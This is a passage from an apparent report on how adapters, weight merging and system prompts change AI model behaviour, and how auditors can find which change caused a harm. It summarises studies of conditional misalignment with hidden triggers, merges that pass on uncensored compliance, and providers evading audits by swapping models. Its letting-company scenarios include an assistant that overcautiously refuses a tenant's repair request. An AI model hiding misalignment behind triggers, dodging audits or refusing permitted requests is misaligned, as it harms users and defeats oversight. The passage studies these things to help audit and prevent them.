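Schreiber and Goldstein saved each adapter several times during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they could have stopped training before any was measurable and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. On medical data, stopping early worked in 67 per cent of cases.

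Zhang and colleagues got less encouraging results. In most of their runs, misalignment grew steadily as the model fitted its training data more closely. They also varied the pace of learning during training on financial advice, but no schedule clearly reduced misalignment without making the model learn less well. A safe stopping point may therefore exist for only some datasets, and a deployer can only find out by testing the versions saved during training.

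Other remedies can hide the problem from the tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, were poisonous and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when the user in a question was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with good conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, less than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but a system prompt asking for answers in the form of code raised that to 25 per cent.

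Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time under the same coding prompt, compared with zero for the original model. The remaining risk is small but concentrated in the kind of request the company trained the model to handle.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, so that the model generalises less from it. On GPT-4.1 this reduced misalignment in later tests without a system prompt. Misalignment came back under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", and was especially high under a prompt telling the model that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct. That prompt resembles one of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, though the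 experiment is not evidence about Grok's training. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1, so a deployer who attaches an adapter should retest prompts that were safe before.

Research on remedies has also produced false positives. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but much of the apparent cure came from a difference in the length of the training replies. With reply lengths evened out, the models could again switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Steering helps only partly; in Herbster and colleagues' financial model, an honesty vector cut the misalignment rate from 40.7 per cent to between 21 and 24 per cent.

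### Using several adapters at once

An operator may want one adapter for tone, another for housing law and a third for safety. Adding them gives W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃, with a scaling factor on each adapter. Their effects on behaviour don't add up the way their weights do, because each layer transforms the previous layer's output nonlinearly. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) notes that independently trained adapters interfere with each other when added, and that retraining one model on all the tasks together is expensive and can damage its existing skills. It proposes training a new adapter to use what the existing ones compute without altering them.

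Aharon and colleagues measured the interference on Llama-3.1-8B with four adapters that had passed their checks, for mathematics, programming, general language and medicine. Adding all four at full strength lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent and on programming from 62.8 to 44.5 per cent. Halving each adapter's strength raised the scores to 70.5 and 56.1 per cent. The recovery on mathematics is less impressive because none of the four clearly improved that score alone, so weakening them lost little benefit. Including the adapter built for the wrong version of Llama roughly doubled the loss on mathematics.

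Software can also choose a different combination of adapters for each request. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) picks up to 20 adapters that seem relevant to the input, weights them by relevance and combines their outputs. It found little destructive interference. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that adapters generated by a hypernetwork from different documents resemble one another much more than trained adapters do. Combining the hypernetwork's intermediate results worked better than combining the finished adapters.

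These experiments tested skills and knowledge. They do not show what happens when an adapter for calm replies is combined with one for safety warnings, so an operator has to test each combination it serves. Averaging adapters, or whole models, in chosen proportions is a form of weight interpolation.

### A thousand polite refusals

Suppose the letting company hires a training service for an open-weight model. Its staff are good at declining requests courteously, and it wants the assistant to do the same, so it supplies 1,000 of their letters refusing requests to keep a dog, repaint a bedroom or end a tenancy early. Comparable runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) took 20 to 75 minutes, so training should take less than two hours on one processor. This is far too little computing to reach the European Union's threshold at which someone who modifies a model takes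 on a developer's duties.

The letters contain no examples of staff agreeing to requests, because staff usually did that by telephone. The adapter makes the assistant more courteous but also more likely to refuse. When the tenant with the faulty boiler asks for an engineer, the assistant apologizes and says it can't arrange a visit.

Research on safety training makes this outcome plausible. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models that learned to refuse harmful requests also rejected more than 20 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful. The tendency appeared early in training and could spread to normal requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to refuse a harmless request the closer its meaning was to features they had learned to associate with refusal. A request for a repair is close in meaning to a request for permission to redecorate.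 Both studies trained models on harmful requests, so their refusal rates don't carry over to a lettings desk.

The refusals in the data may be only part of the cause. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) trained models for safety without any examples of refusal, and at a given level of safety they became just as prone to refuse harmless requests. Deleting the bluntest letters might not help the company, then. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* recommends adding harmless examples that closely resemble the refused ones. Here, those would be written records of staff agreeing to repairs, inspections and reasonable alterations.

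The company chose the letters but not the general reluctance the model learned from them. Someone who knew how the office worked could have noticed that the file contained only refusals. The training service also had the file, but no particular reason to read it or to know about the telephone calls. The developer of the open model never saw any of it. The tenant sees a courteous letter much like the ones the company's staff have always sent, and has little reason to suspect a fault in the software.

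If the company has kept the adapter separate, it can restore the old behaviour from the next reply by detaching the adapter. It can also lower the scale s, although halving s may not halve the refusals. If the company merged the adapter and deleted the original model, it first has to obtain the same version of that model again.

### What an auditor needs to rerun the change

The record starts with the adapter's two files and the exact version of the base model, since an adapter made for Llama 3 can load on Llama 3.1 and behave differently. It should state whether the company merged the adapter into the base model, and at what scale. An auditor who compares two adapters should compare the products BA, because different pairs of matrices B and A can have the same product. For a generated adapter, the company should also keep the source text and the version of the hypernetwork.

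The record should include the complete training data in its original form, with a note of where it came from and what the company left out. In this case the most useful entry would be a note that the office granted requests by telephone. The record should also include the training settings and the versions saved during training, so an auditor can find out when a side effect appeared and whether an earlier version would have avoided it.

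The company should run the same tests before and after training and keep both sets of replies. Some questions should be unrelated to the training data, and others should closely resemble it, with the same letter format and the system prompt the service uses, because misalignment sometimes appears only under those conditions. For the tenants' assistant, the tests should include requests the company ought to grant.

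If the server switches or combines adapters, it should log which ones it applied to each reply and with what weights. The auditor can then rerun the tenant's message with and without those adapters and compare how often each version offers to send an engineer.

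## Weight interpolation

Anyone who wants to average the weights of several models needs copies of those weights, but no training data and often no graphics processor.

### The formula

Take two models that began as copies of the same model and then had further training towards different values. If their weights are A and B, the mixed model has

new weights = (1 − m)·A + m·B,

where m is the share of B. Software applies the formula to each weight separately. Setting m to 0 gives back the first model, and setting it to 1 gives the second.

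To see what the mix does, suppose each model has only one weight, x, with A = 1 and B = 3. The first model was trained on the reward −(x − 1)², which is higher the closer x is to 1, and the second on −(x − 3)², which is higher the closer x is to 3.

| m | x | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | −4 | 0 |

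The halfway model scores −1 on both rewards, while each parent averages −2 across the two. Interpolation also gives exactly the same result as retraining here. If a developer trained a model on (1 − m) times the first reward plus m times the second, the best x would be 1 + 2m, the same value the formula gives.

That match depends on the two rewards having the same shape. If the second were −4(x − 3)², training on an equal combination would give x = 2.6, and an operator would need m = 0.8 rather than 0.5 to reach it.

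### Barriers between models

Averaging fails when the models between A and B are worse than both. Suppose the error is (x − 1)²(x − 3)². It is zero for both parents, at x = 1 and x = 3, but 0.56 at m = 0.25 and 1 at m = 0.5. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard measure, the loss barrier, which is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends. In this example it is 1.

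Real models can have barriers because different models can do the same computation in different units. One model may use its first internal unit to detect danger and its second to detect anger, while another does the reverse. Averaging them produces two units that each respond weakly to both. The 2025 paper *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* measured the damage in small, separately trained models that recognise handwritten digits. In one set-up, the models were about 97 per cent accurate, and plain averaging lowered accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. Rearranging the units to match before averaging reduced the drop to about 2 points.

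According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight-line averaging commonly works when the models share an early part of their training or when someone has matched up their units. Versions of one pretrained language model meet the first condition, and fine-tuning usually moves their weights only a short way. This makes a barrier less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Testing a mix that is close to one of the original models can also mislead. Kiss and colleagues mixed pairs of separately trained image models after matching their units. In models 16 times the standard width, accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 points when about 10 per cent of the mix came from the other model, then fell as the mix approached equal shares.

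### Rewarded soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one copy of a model for each reward, all from the same starting weights, and averaged the copies' weights in proportions chosen afterwards. Changing the proportions adjusts the balance between preferences, so two training runs cover every balance between two rewards. The usual approach needs a new run for each balance.

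Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight language model, which they used to summarise news and Reddit posts, answer technical questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. For summaries, one reward model favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They compared the interpolated models with models retrained for different balances of the two rewards, measuring the area between each method's results and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Interpolation did worse than retraining on news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

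The results were similar outside text. In image captioning the two methods tied at 0.140, and setting m equal to the user's preference was close to the best choice. In a simulation of a walking figure, with one reward for speed and another that also penalised large movements, retraining for an even balance did slightly better than mixing.

These rewards conflicted less than values can. The reward models for the assistant all judged whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in how they were built. The theory covers only simple rewards like those in the one-weight example. Rame and colleagues also warn that personalised models could reinforce people's biases. They suggest keeping personalisation within bounds set by models trained on diverse, carefully inspected rewards.

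### Task arithmetic

A more general method works with what each model learned. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, trace it to a 2023 paper by Ilharco and colleagues. If S is the shared starting model, the differences A − S and B − S are called task vectors, and the new model has

new weights = S + a·(A − S) + b·(B − S).

When a and b add up to 1, S cancels out and this is ordinary interpolation. Otherwise the result can lie outside the range between the parents. For example, if S = 0, A = 1 and B = 3, setting both a and b to 1 gives 4. Setting a or b to a negative number subtracts what a model learned, so an operator can use the method to weaken a trait as well as add one.

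Common variants edit the task vectors before combining them. TIES drops small changes and picks one direction for a weight when the vectors move it in opposite directions. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest.

### Mixing for a person, and mixing to repair

Few users could say what proportion of each model they want, so Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, inferred the proportions from users' choices between pairs of outputs. For each of three tasks, they trained between 16 and 29 adapters, each for one quality. A statistical procedure then estimated how much a user cared about each quality and used those estimates as the proportions, with no further training for that user. A user who had made no choices got equal proportions.

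After 100 choices, the personal mix beat the equal mix in 91.7 per cent of decided comparisons for summaries of radiology reports, 77.1 per cent for image captions and 64.3 per cent for stories. Most of the "users" were language models playing a persona, and they also judged the results. A small trial with people gave similar results. Shen and colleagues caution that even an accurate estimate of someone's priorities doesn't guarantee that the mixed model will reflect them.

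Other work uses mixing to repair side effects of training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed the weights of models from before and after instruction training. That training had made the models overconfident. On one science test, average confidence rose from about 40 to over 90 per cent without a matching gain in accuracy. Mixing partly reversed this, and for each of the two largest Gemma 3 models, the best mix was over 4 points more accurate on a knowledge test than the instruction-trained version. But mixes closer to the original model produced more toxic output and followed instructions less well.

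The same approach can limit the loss of safety from fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) did this without extra safety data by averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025) mixed only selected layers. In a Llama-2 model tuned for school mathematics, this cut harmful answers on one test from 27.8 to 7.5 per cent and kept accuracy near the best achieved.

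### Inheriting a parent's faults

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that popular merging methods pass on a parent model's misalignment along with its skills. They proposed including safety examples in the data used to choose how to mix the models.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues measured how the effect grows with the faulty model's share of the merge. They built 120 merged models from three open-weight models and gave each the same 400 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20 per cent of the requests on its own. Adding an "uncensored" version raised this to 26 per cent at a weight of 0.2, 46 per cent at 0.6 and about 61 per cent at full weight. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate rose from 17 to 54 per cent. The four merging methods gave almost the same results. Mistral-7B, which complied with 48 per cent before merging,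 became less safe even when the added model had learned only mathematics.

Their remedy removes the part of a task vector that overlaps with the directions governing refusal. At a weight of 0.6, it brought Qwen's rate back down from 46 to 18 per cent with no loss in mathematics. Against a model that someone had uncensored by further training, it lowered the rate only from 47 to 45 per cent. Tests with fixed requests also understate the risk, because merges that looked equally safe on them differed widely in safety when testers adapted their prompts to the model.

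In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified the weights most important to each parent model and kept the parents' changes to those weights from conflicting. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Llama-3 assistant and programming model | Mistral assistant and mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant alone | 21.5 | 54.75 |
| Specialist alone | 61.25 | 46.0 |
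| Merged by task arithmetic | 38.0 | 55.75 |
| Merged by TIES | 45.0 | 62.0 |
| Merged by LED-Merging | 14.75 | 16.0 |

The safety gain came with a lower score in mathematics. A Llama-3 assistant scored 81 per cent on school mathematics and a mathematics model scored 79, but *LED-Merging* combined them into a model that scored 50. Other merging methods that gave usable answers scored between 55 and 60.

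### Testing the ends does not test the middle

Every value of m makes a different model. In the Mistral column, both conventional merges were less safe than either parent, so a tester who tested only the parents would have missed the problem.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found a larger loss when they mixed two models trained for safety. One was trained to grade how harmful medical requests were on a four-point scale, and was correct 77 per cent of the time. The other was trained to refuse disguised harmful requests, and refused 88 per cent of them. An equal mix of the two still refused 81 per cent of the disguised requests but graded only 12.7 per cent of the medical requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

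The likely cause is that the refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far, so it had more influence even at equal shares. When Choudhary and colleagues trained both parents on the same number of examples, the plain average still lost its ability to grade. They tested one pair of small models, and only at m = 0.5. Because large changes are not always the important ones, *MAPES* (2026) favours changes that move a model towards preferred replies for each value.

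These results weaken Rame and colleagues' proposal for keeping personalisation within bounds, because inspecting the rewards, or even the parents trained on them, doesn't show how every mix will behave. A service that lets m vary between users would need to test the whole range it offers. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found that accuracy changed smoothly with m in larger models and more erratically in small ones, so widely spaced tests are less informative for a small model. They measured general abilities, and the frequency of a rare safety warning may change differently with m.

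### Long and missing ancestries

The person who merges models may know little about them. Hugging Face, the main public collection, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that Hugging Face's field for naming a model's parent is optional and that nobody verifies it. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30 per cent of models named a parent. Merged language models are popular starting points for further models, so one undocumented merge can have many descendants.

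The weights preserve some evidence of the merge. If an investigator finds a weight x = 1.5 and knows that the parents' weights were 1 and 3, then m = (1.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.25. Bin Adil and Aamir applied this reasoning to a sample of a model's weights and recovered the published proportions of one merge to within 0.011. Their tool works only if it is given the right candidate parents, and it can't reliably separate the shares of closely related ones. It also can't detect that a model learned from another model's outputs.

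### Seventy parts assistant, thirty parts complaints desk

Suppose the letting company runs an open-weight assistant that tenants find curt. An employee downloads a complaints-desk version of the same model from a public collection and mixes the two with m = 0.3, without training anything. The download page lists one parent model, but the publisher had made the complaints-desk version by mixing three.

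The employee gives each parent 50 messages about gas, and each warns the tenant at least 48 times. The general assistant detects the danger and writes its own warning, while the complaints-desk version adds a standard paragraph whenever it detects a gas appliance. Neither process works reliably in the mix, which would have given a warning for only 30 of the 50 messages. Nobody tests the mix, and the tenant with the faulty boiler gets a friendly reply with no warning. Choudhary and colleagues' result makes this loss plausible, though they tested the grading of requests, not warnings to tenants.

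The company chose the parent models and the proportions. The people who trained those models chose each one's values, but not this combination. Nobody outside the company could have tested the mix before the employee made it, so the company was best placed to foresee the injury. The publisher of the complaints-desk version could have helped by listing all three of its parent models.

The company can find out the value of m only if the employee wrote it down, because the mixed file looks like any other model. The tenant sees neither the number nor the parents. The company can reverse the setting by serving the original assistant again. If it has deleted that model but kept the other parent, it can compute A = (new weights − m·B)/(1 − m). In the one-weight example, the mix at m = 0.3 is 1.6, and (1.6 − 0.9)/0.7 gives back 1. With real files, rounding errors make the result less exact, especially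 when m is close to 1.

### Parents, proportions and the model actually served

An auditor needs the exact file for each parent model, since a name on a download page may cover several versions. The record should trace each parent back to the original pretrained model and mark every gap. *Model Maps* (2026) offers a format for recording these dependencies and includes entries for 15 model families, filled in by hand from public technical reports. A small publisher's merged model may have no such report.

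The record should give the proportions for every layer, if they vary, and the merging method with its settings, including any random seed. For adapters, it should also state whether the software averaged each of the two matrices separately or averaged their products, because the results differ. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, 1 and 1 in one adapter and 3 and 3 in the other, averaging the products gives (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, while averaging the matrices first gives 2 × 2 = 4.

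The most important tests are on the mix that tenants used. The company should run the same messages through both parents, the mix at m = 0.3, and mixes at a few nearby values, and keep all the replies. If the service changes m for different users, it should log the value used for each reply so that the auditor can rebuild that model and resend the tenant's message.

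## What outside testing can show about the source of a behaviour

A tenants' group that suspects a letting company's assistant of discouraging complaints can't open the company's records, but it can send the assistant messages and read the replies. With enough replies, the group can establish that the assistant tends to discourage complaints, but not whether the cause is a prompt, a steering vector, a reward model, altered weights or the developer's original training.

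### Two systems with identical replies

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves this for changes to a model's next-word scores. Let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives to word w after some text. Let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities that doesn't allow a word P rules out. An operator adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the score of each word. By the softmax formula, the new probability is then proportional to

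P(w)·e^(log(Q(w)/P(w))) = P(w)·Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w).

The values of Q already add up to 1, so the adjusted model produces exactly Q. Another model, trained to produce Q without any adjustment, would give the same replies with the same probabilities. An auditor could not tell the two systems apart from their replies, however many were collected.

The three boiler replies from the decoding example illustrate the arithmetic, if each reply counts as one word.

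| Reply | Original model, P | Target, Q | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| Calm warning | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Reassurance with no warning | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

Before rounding, each added amount is the calmness reward (0, 1 or 2) minus 0.77, and the rescaling cancels the 0.77. A tenant couldn't tell whether a company was reweighting its replies for calmness or a developer had trained a model to answer in these proportions.

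Camargo proves the result only for changes to the final scores, then argues that it also holds for hidden prompts, steering vectors and further training. In practice, a prompt and an adapter would rarely produce the same probabilities for every possible message, so real systems may leave clues that the ideal pair in the proof would not. The paper is conceptual, and Camargo says it does not show that any major provider secretly steers its models.

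### Four kinds of access

How far an auditor can get beyond this limit depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds about the source of a leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to messages the auditor chooses | Evidence that the leaning exists, and of when it changes |
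| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Detection of smaller changes, and sometimes clues to their type |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Experiments on one component at a time |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Evidence of who made which decision |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because it prevents auditors from studying components separately. For instance, an auditor can't test an output filter separately from the model. When they wrote, outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly been black-box.

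*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it gives direct evidence of how the actual system behaves.

Since 2024, researchers have made black-box and grey-box tests much cheaper and more sensitive. Most of these tests detect that something differs but don't identify what.

### Repeated tests over time

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested whether an outsider could notice a provider adding an ideological slant to a system prompt. They asked a model the same five general questions many times before and after a change to the prompt. Software converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, averaged each batch and compared the averages. It then repeatedly shuffled answers between the two batches to estimate how often chance would produce a difference that large.

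With religious prompts on GPT-4o, the test detected 73 of 77 changes and gave one false alarm in 23 unchanged pairs. Another set of prompts included an instruction to let a conspiracy theory guide the model's answers without mentioning the theory, and the test detected all 62 changes. In an experiment based on xAI's real system prompt for Grok 4, it detected all 37 changes and gave no false alarms in 13 unchanged pairs.

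Kröger and Barkett knew that the prompt was responsible because they had changed nothing else. On a live service, a new adapter could produce the same test result. The test also needs answers from before the change, and there are none if a letting company launched its assistant with the sentence about complaints already in place.

Testers can detect smaller changes by tracking word probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details.

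In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Adapter training was the hardest kind to detect. In one small model, a step of it moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full training. The method also works only if the provider returns probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach did so.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied. If their scores differ by d, the first token is e^(d/T) times as likely as the second, where T is the temperature, a decoding setting that makes the choice more predictable when lowered. Suppose two tokens are tied and a tiny change to the model puts one ahead by 0.01. At T = 1 it becomes 1.01 times as likely as the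 other, which an auditor would hardly notice. At T = 0.001 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the auditor sees one answer almost every time instead of a mixture of two.

The researchers scored each test by how often it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. At a cost of about two dollars a year for hourly checks, their method scored 0.9 and the next-best text-only method scored 0.61. They then watched 53 live services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed that, in one of these cases, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

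Outside testing can detect a change that nobody chose to make. The same paper cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### A reference copy

An auditor without earlier replies can compare the service with a trusted source of the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical question of whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test and a separate fingerprinting method to unofficial resellers of well-known models. Both methods detected differences between the official GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini and the models one reseller sold under those names. A pass would have covered only the sampled replies, so it could not have certified a reseller.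 A dishonest provider may also swap the model for only some requests or try to evade known benchmarks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) included both among the attacks it used to compare detection methods.

Honest providers complicate the comparison, because they run the same model at different temperatures or with penalties for repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this. Their software runs each reply through a reference copy and calculates

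z = (surprise of the actual words − surprise the model expects) / standard deviation,

where the surprise of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability. It picks the temperature that brings the total of the z scores closest to zero, which absorbs settings that affect all replies alike. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts from a range of honest set-ups.

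On 26 ordinary services from honest providers, with 200 requests per audit, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. In simulations where a provider secretly answered 10 per cent of requests with another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, calibrated in the same way, detected none of the substitutions they were tried on. The new test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. It almost never detected that substitution when replies were longer.

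The test flagged one provider, which openly added its own system prompt, in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with longer ones. An alarm can therefore result from a different model or from a few extra sentences of instructions, so even an auditor with a perfect copy of the advertised model still faces Camargo's problem.

### Clues in the full set of probabilities

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes a way to narrow down what kind of change was made to a model. At its last step, a model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token. Take a toy model with one internal number, h, three tokens and the matrix (1, 2, 3). Its scores are (2, 4, 6) when h is 2 and (5, 10, 15) when h is 5, and they lie on the same line for every value of h. A new hidden prompt can only change h, so the scores stay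 on that line. If further training changes the matrix to (1, 2, 4), the scores for h = 2 become (2, 4, 8), which are not on the line.

In a real model, the line becomes a space with thousands of dimensions. The paper takes scores that change but stay within the old space as a sign of a new prompt or partial retraining, and a change in the space itself as a sign of full retraining. A small, structured shift in the space would suggest an adapter, but the paper leaves developing an efficient test for this to later work.

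The method can't separate all five ways of setting values. A steering vector in a middle layer affects only h, and so does an adapter that leaves the last matrix unchanged, so either would look like a new prompt. A reward added to the final scores can move those scores off the line without retraining. Providers can also block the method by removing the option that lets customers raise the scores of chosen tokens.

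### Removing one part at a time

A more direct way to find a cause is to remove a suspected part and run the same messages again. Neumann and colleagues follow this logic in their paired tests of system and user prompts, and argue that audits should cover system prompts. A paired test isolates the effect of the text the auditor removes, but any hidden instructions the developer adds stay in place in both runs.

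Steering is harder to remove from outside, but an auditor who can read the running model's activations can find it easily. In the steering example, an activation of (2, 3) became (5, 4). The auditor can run the unsteered weights on the same text to get (2, 3), then subtract that from (5, 4) to get the steering vector, (3, 1). The auditor needs access to the live system because the stored weights don't contain the vector.

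A model can also learn to notice steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and what concept it stood for. The best one detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts absent from its training, named the concept 71.2 per cent of the time and raised no false alarms on unsteered text. After this training, the models were also easier to steer. These models needed special training, so an auditor can't get the same result by asking an ordinary assistant.

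Auditors can also use steering to test a model. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) builds directions for contrasting concepts, so that an auditor can shift a model's activations along one of them and measure how the output changes. This helps locate a bias in the model's computation, but to learn which training decision caused it, an auditor needs access to data and documents, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

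### Why a good result for the model may not hold for the service

A model audit examines the weights under chosen test conditions, while a service audit examines what users receive. Vishwarupe and colleagues' formula, B = f(M, S, C), implies that a model audit can't replace a service audit. To measure how much a prompt can matter, they scored replies from 0 to 2 on how well they helped users check an answer.

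| Model | Plain chatbot | Prompt asking for help with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

A test of the plain models would have ranked Llama first, but Claude was far ahead with the prompt. Each average covers only 12 replies, and the difference across Llama's four prompts was not statistically significant. Claude's result is much firmer because all 12 of its replies with the prompt got the top score.

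Existing benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 and found that none scored whether a reply helps the user check it. To answer the objection that results would be impossible to compare if every service were tested separately, they propose a fixed set of surrounding prompts and tools for all models. They also ask anyone who reports that a model is aligned to state which model, set-up and users the evidence covers, and they accept "not measured" as an entry.

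A service audit has the opposite weakness. It covers everything tenants encounter, but a bad result could come from any part of the service.

### An audit of the tenants' assistant

Suppose the tenants' group hires an auditor who can at first use only the chat window. Camargo suggests testing for commercial bias with mirrored prompts, such as asking for a comparison of two brands in both orders. The auditor adapts this idea by writing 100 pairs of messages about faulty boilers, one asking how to complain about the landlord and the other how to complain about the boiler's manufacturer. The assistant explains how to complain about the manufacturer 71 times and about the landlord 12 times. The difference is 59 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 11 points either way, so the assistant clearly leans towards protecting the landlord.

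The auditor then asks the company for its prompt and buys access to the same model from the developer. The auditor resends the 100 landlord messages in several set-ups and also tries a rival developer's model.

| Set-up | Explains how to complain | Warns of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Live assistant | 12 | 55 |
| Same model, company's full prompt | 13 | 57 |
| Same model, without the sentence about complaints | 70 | 90 |
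| Rival model, company's full prompt | 15 | 89 |
| Rival model, without the sentence | 74 | 92 |

The second row nearly matches the first, so the prompt the company handed over is enough to explain the live assistant's behaviour. If the second row had shown 68 explanations instead of 13, the auditor would know something was missing, such as an adapter, a reward model, an extra instruction or a different version of the model. A close match can't prove that nothing is missing, because another combination of parts could produce the same replies. Attestation could settle whether the live assistant ran this prompt.

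Deleting the sentence restores the explanations in both models, which is strong evidence that the leaning against complaints came from the letting company. The sentence also reduced warnings by 33 in 100 in the developer's model, but by only 3 in 100 in the rival. The company's instruction therefore triggered the loss of warnings, but the loss was large only in combination with this developer's training. The rival's result is also evidence that a developer can train a model to follow such an instruction and still warn tenants.

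If the model had still shown the leaning without anything the company had added, the auditor would turn to the developer for evidence such as the results for earlier versions of the model, the developer's own hidden instructions, and the training data. A developer may refuse to hand these over unless a court orders it to.

An investigator would need emails, approval records and witnesses to establish who wrote the sentence and whether they had dangerous boilers in mind. The tests also measure the assistant only as it was on the day of the audit. If the company rewrote its prompt after the tenant's injury, or the developer replaced the model, the auditor could get 90 warnings out of 100 from a service that would have given 55 on the day the tenant asked.

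## Disclosure, change records and attestation

The tenants' auditor needs evidence from inside the service to learn how the letting company's assistant was configured on the day of the injury, and who configured it. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest as proof of what was running that day.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
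| Published policy | Which values the company intended | The model may not conform to it |
| Published prompts | The wording of one part of the running configuration | The file may be incomplete or out of date |
| Dated change record with a named approver | Who authorised a setting, and when it was in use | The company can omit or alter entries |
| An auditor's private access | Whether the records match the files on the company's machines | Tenants may get a different configuration from the one the auditor sees |
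| Attestation | That particular files and code ran at a particular time | The files may still produce harmful advice |

Attestation is the best evidence of what ran, but it contains nobody's name. To find a person, the auditor needs the change record.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publish

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec but not the system prompts of its products. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google or Meta. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, found the same for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March 2026.

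Anthropic publishes its constitution and dated system prompts for its apps, so readers can compare versions. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.7 no longer included a passage written to stop older models from denying that Trump was president. The newer model's knowledge ran to January 2026, so it didn't need the correction.

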